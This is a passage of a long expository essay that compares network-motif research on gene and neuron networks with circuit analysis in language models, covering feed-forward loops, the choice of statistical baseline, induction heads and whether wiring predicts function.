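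That rules out the simplest geometric explanation, but Itzkovitz and Alon got closer by adding a preferred direction, as if signals flowed from sensory neurons in the head toward motor neurons. The ratios then resembled those in the full worm network, except that the model couldn't explain why so many pairs of neurons connect in both directions. It also failed for the network of strong connections, those with at least five synapses. Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that something beyond geometry shapes the worm's motifs, though their results also suggest that distance and direction together explain a good part of them.

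Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii (2004), in *Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain*, also used a stricter baseline, comparing each pattern's count with the count expected from the smaller patterns inside it. Some patterns of two, three and four neurons were still over-represented, but none of five neurons were. The excess in the worm is therefore not all an artifact, though it seems limited to small groups.

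This has little bearing on genes, since Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves considered a spatial baseline unsuitable for transcription networks. Konagurthu and Lesk (2008) challenged the *E. coli* result more directly in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*. They used the same data and found the same 40 feed-forward loops, but their random networks had an average of 24.1 loops with a standard deviation of 12.3, which gives a *Z*-score of only 1.3. A second method of generating random networks gave similar results.

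Both groups agree on the real count, so they disagree only about the baseline. A likely cause is the treatment of self-loops, which represent factors that regulate their own genes. The *E. coli* data include 577 interactions, 58 of them self-loops. The network in the 2002 motif study has 519 arrows, exactly 58 fewer, whereas Konagurthu and Lesk describe a network with all 577. A self-loop can't be part of a feed-forward loop. But if a program swaps a self-loop's target with another arrow's target, it usually produces two ordinary arrows, one of which leads into a transcription factor. Every feed-forward loop needs an arrow from one factor to another, so these swaps would give the random networks more of the arrows that feed-forward loops need. This explanation is an inference from the totals, and confirming it would require rerunning the count with and without self-loops. The later randomization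 algorithm of Megraw, Mukherjee and Ohler (2013), in *Sustained-input switches for transcription factors and microRNAs are central building blocks*, accounts for both self-loops and large hubs.

Konagurthu and Lesk's yeast result is at least as hard to reconcile with the original claim. They analyzed a newer map with 3,459 nodes and 7,014 interactions, several times the size of the one in the 2002 study. It contains 997 feed-forward loops, compared with an average of 993.5 in its random versions, so the excess found in the older map disappears and the loop no longer counts as a motif. Milo and colleagues had expected motifs to become more significant as networks grew. They had also shown that their motifs survived when they added, removed or rearranged a fifth of the arrows at random, but the differences between the two maps aren't random, because the newer one includes different experiments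 and genes. If self-loops inflated the random baseline here too, correcting for them might restore part of the excess.

For the bi-fan, the answer also depends on what counts as a copy. In the newer yeast map, two factors jointly control 119 genes. Any two of those genes form a bi-fan with the two factors, so this arrangement alone adds 7,021 bi-fans to the total. Konagurthu and Lesk prefer to count it as one large module and to use "bi-fan" only for cases that aren't part of anything bigger. By this rule, *E. coli* has 17 bi-fans instead of 203, and the random networks have 17.5. The rule applies equally to real and random networks, so it doesn't by itself explain why the excess vanished. It does show that most of the 203 bi-fans are parts of larger modules rather than separate circuits.

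### Motifs without selection

Alon's group treated frequency as a clue to function. If a pattern is much more common than chance would predict, natural selection may have kept it because it's useful. A fair baseline isn't enough to support this inference, because ordinary mutations might produce the pattern whether or not it's useful. Solé and Valverde compared motifs to spandrels, the spaces between arches, which are a by-product of building the arches even if someone later decorates them.

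Gene duplication could create a wiring pattern without any selection for what the pattern does. Cells occasionally copy a stretch of DNA by mistake, and at first the copied gene has the same regulators and targets as the original. If one transcription factor controls one gene, duplicating the factor leaves two factors controlling that gene. If the gene is then duplicated too, both factors control the same two genes, which is a bi-fan.

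A feed-forward loop takes slightly more, a duplication followed by a mutation. Suppose factor A controls gene C and its own gene, as half of the factors in the *E. coli* data do. After a duplication, A and its copy B control each other, themselves and C. If a mutation then removes B's control over A, the remaining arrows include A → B, B → C and A → C, which form a feed-forward loop. If A had 20 targets, the same two events would create 20 loops.

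Loops seem to come in batches. In the larger yeast map, Konagurthu and Lesk found that 961 of the 997 loops share both A and B with other loops, forming 114 groups. In 80 percent of the loops, exactly two of the three nodes are hubs. They attribute the batches to preferential attachment, which tends to connect hubs to each other and give them common targets. When one hub controls another, each target they share completes a loop.

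They offer a similar explanation for the scarcity of three-node feedback loops, which some biologists had taken as a sign that evolution avoids them. Three one-way arrows can join three nodes in eight ways, of which six are feed-forward loops and two are feedback loops. Hubs increase the imbalance because they have many more outgoing arrows than incoming ones. If a hub has 2 incoming and 20 outgoing connections, an arrow added at random between two of its neighbors creates a feed-forward loop 91 percent of the time.

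Cordero and Hogeweg simulated a network of genes with sites where proteins could bind, to test whether feed-forward loops would become abundant even if natural selection didn't favor them. The loops did become abundant, as they report in *Feed Forward Loop Circuits as a Side Effect of Genome Evolution*. National Geographic's *Waiting for the Electrician, or Someone Like Him* describes the simulation.

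A simulation of this kind shows that selection isn't necessary, but not that it played no part. Real loops may have arisen by accident and survived because they were useful, and the final wiring diagram could look the same with or without selection. *The Epistemology of Causal Selection*, a philosophical case study of motif research, argues more generally that knowing a system's present causal structure is sometimes not enough, and that one may also need to know the process that produced it.

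A pattern's origin matters less for a catalog than for evolutionary biology. An accidental pattern that did the same thing every time would still belong in the catalog. But if selection didn't produce the pattern, its frequency isn't evidence of function, and biologists have to run experiments to find out what it does.

### Motif counts in neural networks

Interpretability researchers have found feed-forward loops too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) notes that features in its attribution graphs often influence a later feature both directly and through an intermediate one, a pattern it identifies as a coherent feed-forward loop in Alon's taxonomy. The researchers noticed the pattern by eye in individual graphs, including the one for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Zambra and colleagues had already counted motifs in small trained networks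 in 2020, before attribution graphs existed.

In February 2026 a post applied the full method to 99 attribution graphs. Automated screening at LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, rejected the post under a rule against text that relies heavily on language models. The rejection concerned the writing and doesn't show that the analysis is wrong, but no editor or reviewer had checked the figures. They are worth discussing mainly as an illustration of what this kind of count can and can't show.

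The graphs covered tasks such as arithmetic, code, creative writing and factual recall, and ranged from 24 to 433 nodes. Feed-forward loops were over-represented in every graph, with an average *Z*-score of 25.7. As with the multiplier chips, the scores rose with graph size, so the post compared tasks by their significance profiles. It measured how alike two profiles are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the profiles have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. Between tasks, the similarity ranged from 0.90 to 0.998.

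This is weaker evidence of a common building block than it first appears, because the design of the networks already favors the feed-forward loop. Information in a language model flows from earlier layers to later ones, so the attribution graph for a single prompt has no cycles. Itzkovitz and Alon had shown that in their model with completely one-way flow, the feed-forward loop is the only way to connect three nodes all to one another. Any triangle in an attribution graph is therefore a feed-forward loop. Triangles are possible only because skip connections let a layer influence layers beyond the next one. Without them, A could not reach C both directly and through B, so the graph would contain no feed-forward loops.

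A suitable baseline can allow for this by keeping every arrow pointed toward later layers when it rewires the graph. The post describes its baseline this way, but it also reports that three-node cycles were rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones. A graph whose arrows all point toward later layers can't contain a cycle, so at least some of the random graphs must have had arrows that ran backward.

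One-way flow alone could produce a high *Z*-score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a graph has 10,000 triangles. If their arrows pointed in random directions, about 7,500 would be feed-forward loops, because six of the eight possible arrangements are. If the standard deviation of that count were 100, making every arrow point forward would raise the count to 10,000 and the *Z*-score to 25, without changing which features are connected. The real scores may have other causes as well, but separating those from the effect of one-way flow requires repeating the count with a baseline that rules out cycles.

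Even then, clustering could produce an excess. Artzy-Randrup's objection was about neurons that are close together in space, but Itzkovitz and Alon note that distance can also be abstract, as when web pages on similar subjects link to each other. Features probably cluster the same way. Three features about Texas are more likely to influence one another than three chosen at random, and in a one-way graph, any three features that all connect to each other form a feed-forward loop. A high *Z*-score might then mean only that related features connect to each other, which researchers already expect.

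The similarity between tasks can also be read as a limitation, because a pattern that is over-represented in every graph can't distinguish one computation from another. The post found feed-forward loops in the graphs for arithmetic, poetry, and a question about how to make a bomb, which the model declined to answer. In 2002, feedback loops separated the multipliers from the other chips, but attribution graphs can't contain feedback loops, so this method can't tell them apart.

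The small variation between profiles may not come from the tasks. The post reports that the *Z*-scores of 11 of 16 three-node patterns differed significantly between task categories, but if these were raw scores, larger graphs for some tasks could explain the differences. The profiles also depend on the cutoff for how weak an influence can be and still count as an arrow. In the post, profiles of a single graph at different cutoffs had similarities between 0.84 and 0.99, so changing the cutoff could alter a profile at least as much as changing the task from writing a story to writing code.

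## Experiments on single recurring circuits

The most convincing evidence about what a circuit does comes from experiments that use its description to predict how a change to the circuit will affect its behavior, then make the change and check. A few circuits in both fields have done well in such tests, and they make the best case for a catalog.

### A delay in one direction

The textbook chapter *Analysis of feedforward loops* counts 16 versions of the feed-forward loop, because each of its three arrows can activate or repress, and C may need both of its inputs or only one. In one of the most common versions, all three arrows activate. If C needs both A and B, this version should respond slowly when a signal appears and quickly when it disappears.

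Suppose a signal switches A on, and A starts the production of protein B at a constant rate β. Most proteins in growing bacteria are stable, so B becomes diluted only as the cell grows and divides. Its concentration changes at the rate

d*B*/d*t* = β − α*B*

where α = ln 2/τ and τ is the time between cell divisions. B levels off at *B*ₛₜ = β/α, where production and dilution balance. If there is no B at the start, it builds up as

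*B*(*t*) = *B*ₛₜ(1 − e^(−α*t*))

C stays off until B reaches a threshold, *K*. Setting *B*(*T*) = *K* and solving for *T* gives the delay:

*T* = (1/α) · ln[1/(1 − *K*/*B*ₛₜ)]

For a cell that divides every 60 minutes, α = ln 2/60, or about 0.0116 per minute. If the threshold is a fifth of B's final level, the delay is (60/ln 2) · ln 1.25, which is about 19 minutes.

When the signal disappears, A becomes inactive almost at once. Production of C requires both A and B, so it stops even though plenty of B remains. The loop therefore doesn't respond to signals shorter than 19 minutes, and its response to a longer signal stops almost as soon as the signal does.

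The same equations predict a limit to this filtering. A single 15-minute signal is too short to activate C. But if a second 15-minute signal follows after a 15-minute gap, enough B remains for C to turn on about 7 minutes into the second signal.

In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) tested the prediction in the genes that let *E. coli* digest the sugar arabinose. When the bacterium runs short of glucose, which it prefers, a small molecule called cAMP builds up and activates a protein called CRP. In this circuit, CRP is A, an arabinose-sensing protein called AraC is B, and the genes for the digestive enzymes are C.

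The researchers added a gene for a fluorescent protein to track when C was active, and exposed the cells to sudden changes in cAMP. For comparison, they used the genes for digesting lactose, which CRP controls without a feed-forward loop. The arabinose genes lagged about 20 minutes behind the lactose genes after cAMP appeared, but not after it disappeared. Stray pulses of cAMP that occur when *E. coli* moves between growth conditions last about as long as this delay, so the delay may keep the cell from making enzymes it doesn't need.

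The close match between 19 and 20 minutes is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the threshold of 20 percent is an illustrative value, not a measurement. The formula gives 9 minutes with a threshold of 10 percent and more than two hours with 80 percent. The asymmetry is better evidence, because the model predicts it for any threshold that B can reach.

The two sets of genes may also differ in other ways that affect the comparison. Alon's group ran a more direct test on the genes for flagella, the rotating tails that bacteria swim with. In that circuit, either input can keep C going, so the model predicts a delay at shutdown instead. The group found a delay of about an hour, which disappeared in cells without a working copy of B's gene.

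### Reaching the right level sooner

The build-up equation also implies that a stable protein needs one cell cycle to reach half its final level. A higher production rate doesn't shorten this time, because it raises the final level in proportion. In *Negative Autoregulation Speeds the Response Times of Transcription Networks*, Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon (2002) studied a faster circuit, in which a transcription factor represses its own gene. More than 40 percent of known transcription factors in *E. coli* do this.

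Call the factor's concentration *x*, and let *k* be the concentration at which it halves its own production. Then

d*x*/d*t* = β/(1 + *x*/*k*) − α*x*

When the repression is strong, production is close to β*k*/*x* for most of the rise. Multiplying both sides by 2*x* then gives an equation for *x*²:

d(*x*²)/d*t* = 2β*k* − 2α*x*²

This has the same form as the equation for simple build-up, but with twice the rate, so

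*x*(*t*)/*x*ₛₜ = √(1 − e^(−2α*t*))

The concentration reaches half its final level after 0.21 cell cycles, when the expression under the root equals one-quarter. The gene starts production at its full rate, and the product slows further production as it accumulates.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared two artificial circuits in *E. coli*. In the first, a fluorescent protein accumulated with no feedback and took one cell cycle to reach half its final level. In the second, they fused the fluorescent protein to TetR, which represses its own gene. This circuit took about 0.2 cell cycles, close to the prediction of a formula with no adjustable constants. At later times, the protein level rose somewhat faster than the model predicted.

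The experiment had a built-in control, because the researchers switched the circuits on with a chemical that inactivates TetR. As long as enough of the chemical remained, the second circuit had no working feedback, and its output rose as slowly as the first circuit's. The speed therefore depends on the feedback and not on some other detail of how they built the circuit.

This result complicates the arabinose calculation, because AraC also represses its own gene. If that repression were strong, AraC would reach a fifth of its final level in less than 2 minutes instead of 19, and a 20-minute delay would require a threshold of about 60 percent of the final level. The loop's catalog entry is therefore not enough to predict the length of the delay. A researcher would also have to notice that a second entry, for self-repression, applies to B, and measure how strong the repression is.

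In *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006) looked for a similar acceleration in a natural circuit. When glucose runs out, CRP activates the genes for digesting galactose. It also activates the gene for GalS, which represses those same genes. The galactose genes should start strongly and then slow down as GalS builds up, overshooting their final level before settling.

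The galactose genes did overshoot their final level, and they reached half of it in 0.34 cell generations. The lactose genes took more than one generation to reach half their final level. So did the galactose genes when the researchers added a sugar that stops GalS from binding. When the researchers instead deleted the main site where GalS attaches beside the galactose genes, the response took about one generation.

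The deletion removed more than the loop, because a second repressor, GalR, uses the same site and has a stronger effect than GalS. However, other factors don't appear to control GalR, and a constant amount of it should lower the output throughout without causing an early burst, so the loop is still the better explanation. The result also matters because the loop did what the three-gene model predicted despite several other feedback loops around it. For example, the enzymes break down the galactose that triggers their production, and galactose stimulates the pumps that bring in more of it.

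### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit in language models is made of attention heads and continues text that has started to repeat. At each token (a word or fragment of a word), an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights.

Suppose the text so far is "blue fox ran far blue". The circuit predicts "fox" in three steps.

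1. In an early layer, one head looks back by exactly one position and adds a note to each token about the token before it.
2. In a later layer, a second head works at the final "blue". It searches for a position with the note "preceded by blue".
3. It finds the second position, reads the token there, and raises the probability that "fox" comes next.

| Position | Token | Note from the first head |
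|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none |
| 2 | fox | preceded by "blue" |
| 3 | ran | preceded by "fox" |
| 4 | far | preceded by "ran" |
| 5 | blue | preceded by "far" |

The second head is the induction head, and the first is a previous-token head. Their cooperation depends on how attention computes its weights. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

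The query *q*ᵢ is a list of *d* numbers that encodes what kind of content is relevant to position *i*, and the key *k*ⱼ encodes what kind of content position *j* contains. The sum runs over all the positions that the head can attend to. In the example, the query at position 5 encodes "blue", and the key at position 2 matches it only because the first head has added the note. A standard model with a single layer of attention has no earlier head to add the note, so the circuit can't form. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism from the weights of small two-layer models.

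If this description is right, the mechanism should also work on a random sequence that appears twice, because it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. The model can't have memorized such a sequence or use grammar to predict it. Researchers now identify induction heads largely by checking whether, on these sequences, a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and makes that token more likely to be predicted next.

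In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much broader claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of all sizes. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to improve its later predictions. They measured it by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th.

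Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from ablation in small models. In models with only attention layers, nearly all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Most language models also contain layers of ordinary neurons. In small models with both, ablation still showed that the heads contributed, but the researchers considered it only medium-strength evidence that the heads contributed the majority.

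Models with at least two layers go through a short period of training in which induction heads form and in-context learning improves abruptly, but one-layer models don't. In another experiment, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention rule so that each key could include information from the previous token, which the first head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is causal evidence that the improvement depends on the model being able to form induction heads, though the altered rule could also have helped the model in other ways.

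For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads appeared at about the same time as in-context learning improved, but something else that developed in that period could have caused the improvement. In a larger model, some heads that passed the copying test also did more abstract things, such as attending to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. These examples made a broader role plausible but didn't show how much of the model's in-context learning depended on these heads.

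In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) later ran ablations in two larger models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and InternLM2 with 20 billion. Removing the small share of heads that scored highest as induction heads reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32 percent, which brought it close to guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of having examples in the prompt.

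These results seem to support the broad claim, but a head with a high induction score may also do something else. The answer to the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" is "small", which doesn't appear in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it. Other researchers had identified function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task (here, giving a word's opposite). Adding that output to an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task there.

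In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. Some heads scored highly as both. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with a few examples much less when the researchers spared these overlapping heads. Accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt also noted that ablations can affect this accuracy differently from the drop in prediction error that Olsson and colleagues used to measure in-context learning. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "in-context learning" means.

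Induction heads might still be necessary as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and suggested that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models need this stage. During training, the researchers ignored the model's error on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7 percent of the tokens. The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads. On 21 tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, it performed about as well as a normally trained model, and better on 13 of them. Copying may help function-vector heads develop, but this result makes it unlikely that those heads require it.

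The narrower claim, that induction heads copy repeated text, has held up better. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meanings of whole words. When the researchers ablated the token-copying heads, models tended to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Someone with a catalog entry for the token-copying heads could have predicted the loss of exact copying but not the paraphrasing, which depends on a second circuit that does a similar job.

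### Curve detectors written by hand

Ablation can show that a model needs a component without showing that anyone understands it. A stricter test of understanding is to replace the component's trained weights with new ones written only from a description of how it works. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for InceptionV1's curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*.

The researchers traced the curve detectors back through the earlier layers. The first layer detects edges at different angles, and the next layers combine these into lines and then into simple curves. A full curve detector responds to short segments arranged along an arc, each tilted slightly more than the one before. Segments that bend the opposite way inhibit it. The researchers then wrote a program that filled in the weights according to these rules. The same rules, rotated, could be used for all ten detectors.

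The handwritten detectors responded to curves much as the trained ones did, each most strongly to its own orientation. The researchers then put them into InceptionV1 in place of the originals. Removing the curve detectors had made the model worse at classifying photographs, and the replacements recovered part of the lost accuracy.

This result is strong evidence that the description contains a working algorithm for detecting curves, because the program had no access to the trained weights and nothing the researchers had overlooked in them could contribute. The researchers still had to study the trained network closely to choose the rules, which took far more work than recognizing another copy of the circuit would.

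The missing performance is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from the original's many unexplained small weights. Some may also reflect a mismatch with the later layers, which were trained with the original detectors. If a replacement responded to the right curves at a slightly different strength, those layers might process its output incorrectly even though the account of curve detection was correct. Retraining only the later layers could help separate the two explanations, since it would repair a mismatch in strength but couldn't restore information that the new detectors failed to supply.

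### Were these the easy cases?

Alon's textbook on biological circuits persuaded some readers that evolved systems are much easier to understand than they look. Others objected online that a textbook can only explain mechanisms that somebody already understands. If some mechanisms are simple and others are hopelessly tangled, the book would contain the simple ones, and readers would learn little about the rest.

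One of these critics added that the filter also applies to the network maps. A transcription network contains only the interactions that biologists have detected, and loops and complicated connections are harder to detect than simple ones, so a map could look tidier than the cell's actual network.

A defender of the book replied that unexplained systems aren't necessarily opaque, because biologists haven't studied some of them yet. On this view, the best evidence that a system is opaque is that people have tried to understand it and failed. The examples should still make a reader more optimistic about systems that nobody has tried to understand, unless there is reason to think that systems vary enormously in difficulty.

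The same defender suggested that biological circuits also look different from systems we have theoretical reasons to consider opaque, such as pseudorandom number generators. He admitted that he couldn't define the difference precisely, which makes the distinction hard to apply to a new case.

A system's shortest accurate description could be too long for anyone to hold in mind. This possibility counts against another reader's view that the claim is trivial because a clever person can understand almost any mechanism with enough effort. For a catalog, the effort each circuit takes matters more than whether it can be understood in principle. If each circuit needed a description thousands of pages long, researchers could be right about every one and still never finish the catalog.

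The way researchers found these circuits partly answers the objection. Alon's group singled out the feed-forward loop because it was frequent, before testing what it does, so they didn't choose it for being easy to understand. But they chose to test it in the arabinose, galactose and lactose genes of *E. coli*, which are among the most thoroughly studied in biology and which researchers already knew how to switch on and off.

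The number of tests is also small. Mangan and colleagues counted 138 feed-forward loops in an updated map of *E. coli* in 2006, and the arabinose, galactose and flagella experiments cover only three of the systems that contain them. Even if biologists had picked three loops at random and all three had behaved as predicted, the success rate across the network could still be as low as 37 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Thirty successes out of thirty would raise that minimum to about 90 percent.

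*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper acknowledges that its published examples are mainly the successes. The figure is rough and depends on the researchers' own judgment of what counts as satisfying, and a failure may reflect the limits of the method rather than a complicated circuit. Even so, it suggests that the published examples make circuits look much easier to explain than most have been so far.

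## Whether the same wiring does the same thing

A catalog entry saves work only if researchers can tell what a circuit does by recognizing its wiring. The *E. coli* experiments give some reason to doubt that they can. All three arrows activate in both the arabinose and the flagella circuits, but the arabinose circuit delays its response when a signal appears, and the flagella circuit does so when the signal disappears. Cells have few such matched pairs, so biologists have turned to simulation, where they can keep the wiring fixed and vary everything else.

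### Opposite responses from the bi-fan

In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) simulated the bi-fan, a circuit in which regulators X and Y each act on targets Z and W. They used about 30 equations to track the numbers of molecules as regulators attached to DNA, the cell read the genes, and proteins built up and broke down. They based the rate constants on laboratory measurements.

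Four of their variants came from yeast genes whose interactions other biologists had described, and they added a fifth, C′. In variant C, both regulators activate both targets, and each target needs both regulators. In C′, either regulator is enough. In A and D, each target has one activator and one repressor, while in B only one target does.

With steady inputs, C behaved as an AND gate and C′ as an OR gate, so a single active regulator left C off and switched C′ on. Variant A passed its two inputs through as its two outputs. All these runs used the same rate constants, so the differences came from the signs of the arrows and the rules for combining them. The researchers also applied hour-long pulses, to both regulators together or to one after the other, and the responses varied in size, steepness and timing. In another version, Y blocked a gene if it attached first, but was needed to activate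 the gene if X was already there. That circuit could respond differently to a strong X signal with a weak Y signal than to the reverse.

The contrast between C and C′ is the sharpest result, but C′ is hypothetical, so the contrast shows only what a bi-fan could do. The yeast examples did, however, include both coherent and incoherent versions. A supporter of catalogs could fairly reply that an AND gate and an OR gate should have separate entries. The 2002 motif test groups them together, because it counted its 1,812 yeast bi-fans by wiring alone.

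### Every circuit of three genes

*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) examines every possible three-gene circuit in a simplified model. Each gene is either on or off, and a table gives its next state for each of the eight combinations of the three genes' states. Biologists call these tables signal-integration logic, the rule by which a gene combines its incoming signals. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables per gene, and so 256³ = 16,777,216 possible circuits. An arrow from one gene to another exists only if the first gene's state can affect the second gene's next state.

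The circuits fall into 104 wiring patterns. The motif test uses 13, excluding patterns with genes that regulate themselves and patterns with unconnected genes.

Payne and Wagner defined a function as a pair of states: a circuit's starting state and the steady state it reaches. They also counted a set of such pairs as a function, because a circuit can reach different steady states from different starting states. This gives 32,399 possible functions. About a third of the circuits had no function because they never settled from any starting state.

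| Wiring pattern | Functions it can perform |
|---|---|
| Three-gene feedback loop | 12 |
| Feed-forward loop | 64 |
| No arrows at all | 64 |
| Median of the 104 patterns | 994 |
| All nine possible arrows | 28,990 |

No single function dominated any pattern. Even with all nine arrows, the most common function appeared in only 2 percent of the circuits.

Inferring the wiring from the function was also difficult. Seventy-seven percent of the functions could be performed by more than one pattern, and eight could be performed by all 104. But a biologist could rule out many patterns by testing a circuit from several starting points. On average, 89 percent of the patterns could produce a given pair of starting and final states, and only 42 percent could produce two given pairs. The share kept falling as more pairs were added.

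These results add to the doubts about using a pattern's frequency as a clue to its function. Even if natural selection made a pattern common because of one thing it does, the pattern could do many other things too, and its excess over random networks would look the same whichever function selection had favored. Payne and Wagner therefore conclude that this excess can't reveal the selected function.

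However, the figure of 64 for the feed-forward loop is little evidence about that loop in particular. Nothing regulates gene A in this model, so A settles to a fixed value after one step, then B settles, then C. The circuit always ends in the same state wherever it starts, just as three unconnected genes do. Different tables can make that final state any of the eight possible ones, and eight starting states times eight final states makes 64. The count doesn't measure the timing of the loop's response, which is what distinguishes the loop in experiments. Payne and Wagner acknowledge that their model can't represent delays or faster responses, and they also left out oscillations.

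Their arrows also have no signs, which can determine what a circuit does. In a feedback loop A → B → C → A, each gene either copies or reverses the state of the one before it. The circuit never settles if the number of reversals is odd, but if it is even, the circuit can hold either of two states. This gives it three functions: holding one state, holding the other, and being able to hold both. Four of the eight sign combinations have an even number of reversals, which gives the 12 in the table (4 × 3). In this model, then, the signs are enough to tell whether the loop is a two-state memory or an oscillator. Payne and Wagner note that signed patterns might have fewer functions than unsigned ones.

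### What wiring alone can predict

Wiring does predict some things by itself. Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko (2005), in *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization*, asked whether each pattern returns smoothly to rest after a small disturbance. A loop of two genes shows why connection strengths usually matter. Let *x* and *y* be small departures from the resting levels:

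d*x*/d*t* = −0.3*x* + *p·y*

d*y*/d*t* = *q·x* − 0.7*y*

The negative terms represent the breakdown of each product, and *p* and *q* are the strengths of the two connections. The disturbance dies away without oscillating only if *p·q* lies between −0.04 and 0.21. It dies away when both strengths are 0.4 (*p·q* = 0.16) but grows when both are 0.5 (*p·q* = 0.25).

In a feed-forward loop, no effect returns to the gene that started it, so every disturbance eventually fades, whatever the signs and strengths of the connections. Prill and colleagues tested each pattern of three or four nodes with 10,000 random sets of connection strengths and scored it by the share of cases in which it settled smoothly. Patterns without feedback scored 1, patterns with a single two-node loop scored about 0.4, and more tangled ones scored below 0.2.

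Prill and colleagues compared these stability scores with the frequency of each pattern in five networks: gene regulation in *E. coli*, yeast and developing fruit flies, signaling inside cells, and the worm's neurons. Among patterns with the same number of arrows, the stable ones tended to be more over-represented. The feed-forward loop was over-represented in all five networks and the three-node feedback loop in none. Of the 47 four-node patterns with six arrows, 37 had scores below 0.2, and none of those 37 was over-represented in the fruit fly network. Many fully stable patterns weren't over-represented, so they suggest that stability may be necessary for over-representation but isn't sufficient.

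The correlation is real, and it held with two kinds of random network. But a score of 1 means only that a pattern has no feedback, so much of the correlation just reflects how rare feedback is. Konagurthu and Lesk explained the scarcity of three-node feedback loops by the way hubs are wired, without any selection for stability. The correlation alone can't show whether hub wiring or selection for stability is the cause.

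Stability is also too general a property for a catalog. A researcher who finds a feed-forward loop can predict that it will settle, but the same is true of every other pattern without feedback. The signs of the connections narrow the possibilities further. All eight sign combinations of the feed-forward loop are equally stable, yet Prill and colleagues report, citing work from Alon's group, that only two are abundant in *E. coli* and yeast. Alon's classification of the loops as coherent or incoherent therefore separates circuits that the wiring test groups together, and it means a catalog need not give all eight versions equal attention.

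### How many labels an entry needs

Adding labels to a wiring pattern splits it into versions. In the bi-fan figures below, two versions count as the same if they differ only in which regulator is called X or which target is called Z.

| What the entry specifies | Feed-forward loop | Bi-fan |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 1 | 1 |
| Wiring and signs | 8 | 7 |
| Wiring, signs, and whether each target with two regulators needs both or only one | 16 | 24 |

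For a feed-forward loop, four yes-or-no labels are enough to predict whether the response is late at the start of a signal or at its end. They aren't enough to predict the length of the delay, which depends on a threshold, or whether an incoherent loop adapts, which depends on reaction rates. So a few labels can predict the kind of behavior, but predicting its size or duration requires measurements.

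The number of labels grows quickly in larger circuits. A gene with two regulators has 16 possible on-off tables, one with three has 256, and one with four has 65,536. Many of those tables are unlikely in a real cell, but the bi-fan whose behavior depends on binding order suggests that cells aren't limited to simple AND and OR rules.

In the earlier formula, extra versions raise *K*, the number of entries, which is manageable if each version has many copies. The bigger problem in biology is *r*, the time it takes to recognize and check each copy, because finding out which version is in a cell takes experiments on binding, rates and responses. If every copy needs its own experiments, recognizing its wiring saves little time. Ingram and colleagues wrote in 2006 that such data were hard to obtain on a large scale, and in 2015 Payne and Wagner still described predicting a gene's logic from its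 DNA as an outstanding challenge.

### Different circuits for the same task

Research on language models has found the opposite problem, in which circuits with different wiring do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a copying task of the kind induction heads perform. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target.

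The task is the same for common and rare words, so the researchers could change the words without changing the computation the task requires. They grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the training text, matched word lengths across the bands, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They studied five Pythia models, which have public training data and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

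ACDC, an automatic method that tests one connection at a time, extracted the circuits. It overwrites the connection's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC removes the connection. Five models, five conditions and three sets of prompts for each combination gave 75 circuits. The connections ran between whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, not between individual features.

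At first the models seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections than circuits for common words. In the largest model, the rare-word circuits got 92 percent of answers right on common words, but the common-word circuits got only 72 percent right on rare words. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped slightly more than two from different bands.

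Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", because further tests found little difference in what the circuits did:

- They took the core of connections that all five conditions shared and added the connections specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the other bands gained 81 to 97 percent as much as the connections' own band.
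- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions made up at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits, except in the smallest model, which was poor at the task to begin with.
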